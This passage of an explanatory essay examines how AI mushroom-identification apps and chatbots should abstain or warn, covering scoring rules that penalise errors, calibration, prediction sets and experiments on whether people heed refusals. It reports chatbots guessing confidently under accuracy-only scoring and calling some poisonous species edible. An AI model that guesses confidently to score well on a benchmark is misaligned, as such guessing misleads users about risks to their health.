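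*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published successor to that paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. Quesma's forced test does the same when it ranks models by correct names, so a refusal from Muse Spark counts no better than a wrong species.

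They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. Under their rule, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. The same incentive results from giving 0 for an abstention and subtracting *L* points for an error, where

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

With the earlier losses of 100 for a deadly miss and 0.5 for an abstention, the app may say "edible" only if that answer is at least 99.5% likely to be right. The matching penalty for a wrong answer is 0.995/0.005, or 199 points. This scoring would reward a chatbot for abstaining on most doubtful mushrooms, where ordinary accuracy would favor guessing "shiitake".

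Other evidence suggests that greater capability alone does not solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including ones with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain explicitly. Both papers tested models from 2025 on questions with no definite answer, whereas a mushroom always has a true species even when the photograph doesn't reveal it.

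### Telling a model what an error costs

Writing the penalty for a wrong answer into the instructions did little to fix this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Models earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and lost between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, depending on the test. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models kept answering almost every question, even on question sets where they were often wrong. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

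*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar test of 11 leading models, with an "I don't know" option and penalties of up to 100 points. According to Moon's summary of the earlier work in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), stated penalties and thresholds change abstention only partly, if at all.

Moon's own experiments separate the effect of the stated threshold from that of the wording, using 12 versions of four small open models that answered short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule. With *t* at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising *t* from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

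A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that the stakes affect a model's decision to abstain. The model may only be responding to the words "I abstain". Wording can also reduce abstention. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the stated threshold, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the model answered more than 93%. An app that asks a chatbot for a short answer or a bare species name, as Quesma's forced test did, may remove the caution that users see in ordinary chats.

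Larger models may respond better. Moon reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the threshold rose. All four still scored worse than a program that always abstains at thresholds of 75% and 90%.

*Causal Evidence that Language models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models four-way multiple-choice questions with a fifth option to abstain. It modelled how the chance of abstaining depended on the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. According to Moon's summary, confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, causes it. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only if its chance of being right was below 10%.

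These findings are compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because a model can abstain more when it is less confident and still use a cutoff that has little to do with the stated severity of an error. Wang and colleagues measured the confidence that models put into words, which may differ from the internal confidence that affects their decisions. For a mushroom chatbot, the cutoff matters as much as the confidence, because a model that abstains only when its confidence is below 50% will still call many deadly mushrooms edible.

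### Setting the threshold outside the model

Another option is to ask the model for a probability and let ordinary software apply the threshold. Wang and colleagues did this with each model's stated confidence on very hard exam questions. At penalties of 10 or more, it improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. None reached 0, because their stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash was 89% confident on average, with a calibration error of about 50 percentage points.

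Moon corrected the probabilities first. The program asked each model whether its own answer was true, recorded the probability the model gave to "true", and used labelled questions to convert this into a realistic estimate of the chance that the answer was right. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, so they now answered fewer as the threshold rose. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at 50%, but its advantage was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%.

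The correction to the probabilities did not always carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted it on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the program scored worse at a threshold of 75% than it would have by always abstaining. A mushroom chatbot would face the same problem if its developer fitted the correction on Danish photographs and its users lived in California.

In principle, training can also teach a model to follow different thresholds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where τ is the threshold in the request. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. This reward favors answering only when the chance of being right exceeds τ, but the paper notes that it does not ensure that the model estimates that chance accurately. Moon's model,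 which was trained with thresholds of 50% and 90%, also adjusted poorly to a new one. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more.

The developer could ask the chatbot for the probability that a mushroom is dangerous, instead of its name, and use labelled specimens to set the cutoff. The Neyman-Pearson procedure works for a chatbot too, and needs as many dangerous specimens as it does for a purpose-built network. The developer would have to keep the instructions fixed, because asking for a shorter reply can change the probabilities, and repeat the procedure whenever the chatbot's maker replaces the model.

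## Whether people heed a warning or a refusal to answer

An abstention or a verdict of "dangerous" prevents a poisoning only if the forager then leaves the mushroom alone. The poisonings described earlier show that some users act on a verdict of "safe", but not whether users also heed "dangerous" or "can't tell". Experiments with people partly answer that question, though most used tasks far less risky than eating a wild mushroom.

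### Picking mushrooms with an app that is sometimes wrong

The closest evidence comes from psychologists and computer scientists at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria. Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues invented an app called Forestly and asked people to imagine using it to gather mushrooms for a stew. The team's overview, *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* (XAI means "explainable AI"), covers three experiments.

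For each photograph, Forestly showed a ranking of likely species, with each one's percentage and edibility, and an overall edibility score calculated from the ranking. The predictions came from a real network. The team chose species with known lookalikes and included photographs the network had got wrong. Participants judged whether each mushroom was edible and, separately, whether they would pick it, since people might be more careful about the second question.

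The first experiment, with 410 people online, tested two kinds of help. Half of the participants read a short introduction to how the AI worked, and half did not. Within each group, half saw an explanation beside every prediction, consisting of similar example photographs and a heat map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the network. People who saw the explanations made correct decisions significantly more often. The introduction had no significant effect.

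The second experiment took place in 2021 at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz. The team built an indoor forest and hid model mushrooms in it. Visitors used tablets to scan ten of the models and decided which to keep. According to JKU, the aim was a goulash with as many different mushrooms as possible but no inedible ones, so rejecting an edible mushroom and keeping an inedible one both made the result worse. Of 466 visitors, 328 supplied usable data. Explanations again led to more correct decisions, but some earlier findings about people's stated trust in the app did not replicate. Developers testing a warning should therefore record what people pick, because people's ratings of the app may not show whether the warning works.

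The third experiment, reported in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), compared three kinds of explanation: heat maps, example photographs and a newer method that links parts of the image to mushroom-related concepts. Among 501 online participants, example photographs improved decisions most. All three kinds seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. If the network classifies a mushroom as a parasol but the example parasols look nothing like it, the user can see that something is wrong. The overview reports a large benefit from example photographs in such cases, though only two of the test mushrooms fitted this description.

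Explaining a prediction by showing the most similar examples could fail on the most dangerous confusions. If a network mistakes a young destroying angel for a field mushroom, those examples may be field mushrooms that look just like it, and the explanation would reassure the user.

These experiments also count leaving a field mushroom behind and picking a death cap as equal errors, so a rise in correct decisions doesn't show how many poisonous mushrooms people still picked. Participants were not at risk of being poisoned, since nobody was going to eat the mushrooms. Forestly always gave an answer, so the results are evidence about whether people overrule bad advice, but only indirect evidence about whether they accept a refusal.

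Research in other fields suggests that even people who know the subject find it hard to overrule bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and online participants used AI suggestions to judge tutoring sessions. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants about 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions were wrong significantly less often on the same questions.

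Outside mushroom identification, the evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that they helped manufacturing experts and radiologists. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with explanations was a fifth of the rate with unexplained advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual logic puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy, but the explanation that followed raised only their confidence. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and unsure, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people less inclined to effortful thinking but increased it among those more inclined to it. An app's developer can't assume that an explanation that helped at the festival will help every forager.

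### Telling people that the model has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested a refusal directly. Their network classified photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti by whether an animal was present. When its score fell in a middle range, the system deferred to a person. It deferred on about 1% of photographs. These were hard for the network, which was right on only 57.7% of them, compared with 97.8% of the rest.

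In the experiment, 198 people each judged 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the network's guess was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The first two figures below come from the paper, and the last two are approximations calculated from its averages.

| Message beside the photograph | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
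| The model's guess | About 56.5% |
| The model deferred, and its guess | About 59% |

People were more accurate when told about the deferral and less accurate when shown the guess. On photographs where the guess was wrong, they were right only 41.9% of the time when it appeared by itself, which is worse than tossing a coin, and about half the time with the other messages.

Right guesses didn't make up for this. Compared with no message, a right guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to the overlap between human and machine errors. About 70% of unaided judgements already agreed with the network when it was right, but only 45% did when it was wrong, so a wrong guess could mislead more people than a right one could correct. People also followed the guess more often when they were unsure of their own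 judgement.

An app that abstains on a white mushroom but adds "probably a field mushroom" gives the user this kind of guess. The experiment is a good reason to leave the guess out. The case for leaving out "possibly a destroying angel" is weaker, because a user who follows that guess when it is wrong only misses a meal.

Announcing a deferral may not help foragers as much. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people inferred the photographs were difficult and concentrated harder, which is useful when they have to answer, as every participant did. A forager can decline to identify a mushroom, and studying it more closely may simply convince them that it is safe. Even with the best message, people were wrong on 38% of the photographs.

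The participants earned a flat fee, so errors did not reduce their pay. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other data or more expert users. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs also did better when told about the deferral, but the other effects differed between them.

### Giving people a list

A prediction set offers several names, but the user has to make one decision. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a list is not well defined. The coverage guarantee doesn't give the probability that each name is correct for the mushroom in hand.

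Lists of possible answers can still help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks: recognising everyday objects shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Participants got no help, the model's three most probable answers, or a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, so they differed mainly in that the conformal sets grew longer as the model's confidence fell.

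On all three tasks, people did better with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three names. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. The conformal sets helped most when they contained a single name. When the researchers made the sets for this task longer without changing the model, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

Participants chose an answer from the conformal set between 92% and 99% of the time, very close to the coverage they had been told to expect. Relying on the set is sensible on average, but people who do so rarely supply a name it has left out. If "death cap" is missing, few users are likely to think of it. In the object task, people also tended to do worse with help than without it on classes the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries.

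The same researchers later tested whether lists help equally with different groups of people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 participants for tasks with photographs, biographies and voice recordings, and divided the material by the age or gender of the person in it. Ordinary conformal sets often helped participants more with some groups than with others. Giving each group its own threshold, so that all had about the same coverage, widened the gap in all three tasks.

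The cause was the length of the lists. In the photograph task, separate thresholds cut the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but raised the largest gap in average list length from 0.75 names to 3.16. With these lists, the odds of a correct answer were 37% higher than without help for photographs of younger people and 9% lower for photographs of older people, though the 9% decrease was not statistically significant.

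Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal list lengths instead of using separate thresholds. That would be bad advice for a mushroom app, because separate thresholds keep a rare deadly species such as the death cap on the list. Their participants had to pick the one correct label, which was harder with a long list, but a forager only needs to notice that something on the list is deadly. The finding is a reason for the app to abstain or warn whenever a dangerous species is listed, rather than leave people to choose the most likely name.

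Unfamiliar photographs are a harder test of prediction sets. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) assigned 600 people to one of four displays and asked each person to label 16 pictures, choosing from 1,000 classes. The researchers had altered 12 of the 16 pictures with heavy blur, snow or frost. On the easy altered pictures, people who saw only the network's top prediction were right 89.6% of the time, compared with 79.5% for those who saw a prediction set. The table gives the results for the hard altered pictures.

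| Hard altered pictures | No help | Top name | Ten names | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (average 30 names) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Longer sets (average 91 names) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The classifier's top prediction was almost always wrong on these pictures, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no prediction. Prediction sets clearly helped in the first row, but in the second they were no better than showing no prediction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be best in such cases.

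The sets still contained the right name for 90% of the hard altered pictures, an advantage a mushroom app may lack because coverage often drops sharply when conditions change. Nearly half of the people given sets always chose from the list when the picture was altered. That would be disastrous with a species the app has never seen, because its name can't be on the list.

When people with prediction sets gave a wrong answer on unaltered pictures, the right one was on their list 60% of the time. If an app lists "field mushroom, destroying angel" and leaves the choice to the user, the user could make the same mistake.

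Some systems let people choose only from the prediction set. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez compared this restriction with a free choice among 16 labels. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, people were more accurate when restricted, provided the model was well calibrated. The restriction stops people from choosing a name that the model has excluded on good evidence. But it also stops a knowledgeable mushroom picker from entering "death cap" when the app has wrongly left it out, and it can't stop anyone from cooking the mushroom.

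An earlier experiment, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), combined prediction sets with deferral, so people saw a set only when it was short enough to be useful. That comes close to what a mushroom app should do, but the study had only 15 people in each group and used pictures hand-picked to show cases where sets or deferral would help.

### Putting behaviour into the cost rule

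The basic cost rule assumes that nobody eats a mushroom after an abstention or a "dangerous" verdict. Grandvalet and colleagues' version, described earlier, allows for people who ignore an abstention. To allow for ignored warnings as well, let *r* be the share of users who eat a dangerous mushroom after an abstention, and *s* the share who eat one after being told it is dangerous. The expected costs become

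abstain: *c* + *rpM*

"dangerous": (1 − *p*)*F* + *spM*

The table is for a mushroom with a 5% chance of being dangerous and uses the earlier values, *M* = 100, *F* = 1 and *c* = 0.5.

| Output | Everyone complies | *r* = 20%, *s* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Dangerous" | 0.95 | 1.2 |

If all users heed both abstentions and warnings, the app should abstain on a mushroom that is 95% likely to be edible. If a fifth of users ignore an abstention and a twentieth ignore a warning, the app should label the same mushroom "dangerous" instead.

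Setting the two costs equal gives the danger probability at which the app should switch from abstaining to warning:

*p* = (*F* − *c*) / (*F* + (*r* − *s*)*M*)

When *r* and *s* are equal, this is 50%, as before. With *r* = 20% and *s* = 5%, it is 0.5/16, or about 3%. The switching point depends on the difference between the two shares, not their size. For the mushroom in the table, "dangerous" is the better output when *r* exceeds *s* by more than nine percentage points.

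The lower threshold again hardly moves. If everyone who is told "edible" eats, that answer is best up to *p* = *c*/((1 − *r*)*M*), which rises from 0.5% to 0.625%. This rise is perverse because it comes from abstentions protecting fewer people, so a cautious developer can ignore it and keep the threshold at 0.5%.

The formulas simplify slightly by counting a lost meal even when someone ignores a false alarm and eats the edible mushroom, and time spent visiting an expert even when someone ignores an abstention. If these are left out and the same shares of users ignore the app when the mushroom is edible, the two costs in the last column fall to 1.4 and about 1.15, and "dangerous" is still better.

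Behaviour also changes what a certificate for the deadly-miss rate is worth. The earlier app with a deadly-miss rate of 2% abstained on 80 of 100 death caps, called 18 dangerous and called two edible. With the same values of *r* and *s*, and everyone eating after "edible", the number of death caps eaten is

2 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.05 × 18 = 18.9

Sixteen of those come from abstentions. Halving the deadly-miss rate would save one person in this example, while halving *r* would save eight.

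The values of *r* and *s* used here are invented. None of the experiments described above followed foragers after an app had declined to answer. Most studies of how far people rely on AI don't involve the people who would use the system. In a table of 18 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 16 recruited paid online workers and one recruited users. Online workers might ignore abstentions more often than foragers, since nothing is at stake for them, or less often, since they haven't spent a morning foraging.

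The relevant *r* is also the share who eat when the mushroom is dangerous, not the share who ignore abstentions in general. Experienced pickers might overrule the app mainly when they are right, which would make *r* lower than that general share. The Serengeti results suggest otherwise, because people tended to be wrong on the same photographs as the network.

### Warnings that people stop reading

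The adjusted rule treats *s* as a fixed number, but it may rise if the app warns more often. Moving the switching point from 50% to 3% would label many edible mushrooms "dangerous". If users notice and *s* rises from 5% to 15%, the expected loss from answering "dangerous" for the mushroom in the table becomes 0.95 + 0.75 = 1.7, so that answer is no longer better than abstaining, at 1.5. The share of people who eat a mushroom the app correctly called dangerous also triples, even for obvious death caps.

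Experience encourages people to ignore warnings. If 5% of the mushrooms behind a warning are dangerous, someone who eats ten of them on separate occasions has a 60% chance of coming to no harm and seeing the warning prove wrong every time. Even illness may not correct that impression, because Dimitrova and colleagues note that patients often don't connect their symptoms with mushrooms they ate a day or two before.

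A developer can limit the damage by keeping "dangerous" for mushrooms that probably are dangerous and saying "do not eat" for the rest. That way, the app makes no false claims about doubtful mushrooms. In the formula, this means lowering *r* instead of relabelling abstentions. With *s* at 5%, abstaining on the mushroom in the table has a lower cost than "dangerous" as long as *r* is below 14%. If the new wording brought *r* down from 20% to 10%, plain abstention would again be the right output, at a cost of 1.0.

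This problem is worse with chatbots, because they attach some caution to nearly every answer about a poisonous mushroom. Quesma measured only what the chatbots wrote, so its results don't show how many people would heed the warnings. Some of the warnings contained little information. When shown a brown roll-rim, seven of eight chatbots told the user not to eat the mushroom based on a photograph, but none of the eight mentioned the roll-rim. One answer described the shaggy parasol as edible for many people when cooked, and another called the scaly sawgill edible when young. Both answers then ended with a caution.

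### Asking again until the answer is yes

A forager who gets an abstention can take another photograph or open another app. Trying apps until one says "edible" is much less safe than relying on any one of them. If five apps each have a deadly-miss rate of 1% and err independently, the chance that at least one calls a given death cap edible is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. At a rate of 12%, roughly that of the best models in Quesma's forced test, the chance is 47%.

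In practice the apps' mistakes overlap, so if each app fails on 1% of death caps, the chance that at least one of five fails is between 1% and 4.9%. If all five fail on the same death caps, the chance is 1%, the same as for one app, but the user may then take their agreement as confirmation, as could easily have happened with the roll-rim.

The certificates described earlier don't cover this behaviour, because they apply to one output per specimen. A developer can partly address it by having the app treat photographs taken within a few minutes at the same spot as one specimen. The app would keep the most cautious result until a new picture shows a feature that was missing before, such as the base of the stem. The developer should also test the whole sequence, including the retries, and count a deadly miss if any step labels a deadly specimen "edible".

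The developer can't control what other apps display, but the abstention message can explain why a second opinion from the same picture is worth little: "The stem base is not visible. No app can rule out a death cap from this photograph." This gives the forager a reason to go back and check the stem base. A message that only reads "unable to identify" sounds like a fault in the program, which is a good reason to try a different one.

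### Naming the deadly lookalike

A refusal can be worded generally, such as "Do not eat wild mushrooms identified from a photograph", or specifically, such as "This could be a destroying angel, which can kill. Do not eat it." The mushroom experiments support the specific wording, though only indirectly, since explanations helped most when they gave people a concrete reason to doubt. The example photographs that worked best in those experiments also suggest showing the user's picture beside one of a destroying angel that looks like it.

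Naming the deadly species also makes good use of people's tendency to follow a guess. In the Serengeti experiment, a wrong guess made people more likely to choose the wrong answer. If "could be a destroying angel" sways people in the same way, the usual harm is that they leave a field mushroom uneaten. Adding "probably a field mushroom" sways them towards eating it. Bondi and colleagues measured an average shift of eight percentage points towards the model's guess. If the added words raised *r* by that much, the expected loss from abstaining on a mushroom with a 5% probability of being dangerous would rise by 0.4.

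A specific warning works only if the app includes the right species among the possibilities, which none of the chatbots did for the roll-rim. An app with a known list of species can do better by naming the dangerous species with the highest probability, or by storing the deadly lookalikes of every edible species and always showing them, whatever the network's output. The second method helps when the network gives the death cap almost no probability, but it repeats the same few names, and people may stop reading them.

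A specific warning can also give users a reason to ignore it. In Quesma's test, the chatbot that correctly warned of fool's funnel also explained that a floury smell points to the miller, which is edible. A hopeful beginner who thinks the mushroom smells of flour then has an argument for eating it. It would be safer for the app to ask for evidence that it or an expert can check, and to list only the features that should make the user stop.

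Mushroom clubs could find out which wording works without putting anyone at risk. Foragers on a guided walk would use an app that shows one of two messages at random whenever it abstains. The organisers would record which of those mushrooms go into the basket, and a mycologist would check every basket before anyone went home. Detecting a drop from 20% to 10% in the share kept would take about 200 abstentions for each message, or more if the same people contribute several. Few of those mushrooms would be deadly, so the organisers would be measuring how often people ignore an abstention in general. To estimate *r*, they would need to plant realistic models of death caps and destroying angels along the route, much as the team in Linz did indoors.
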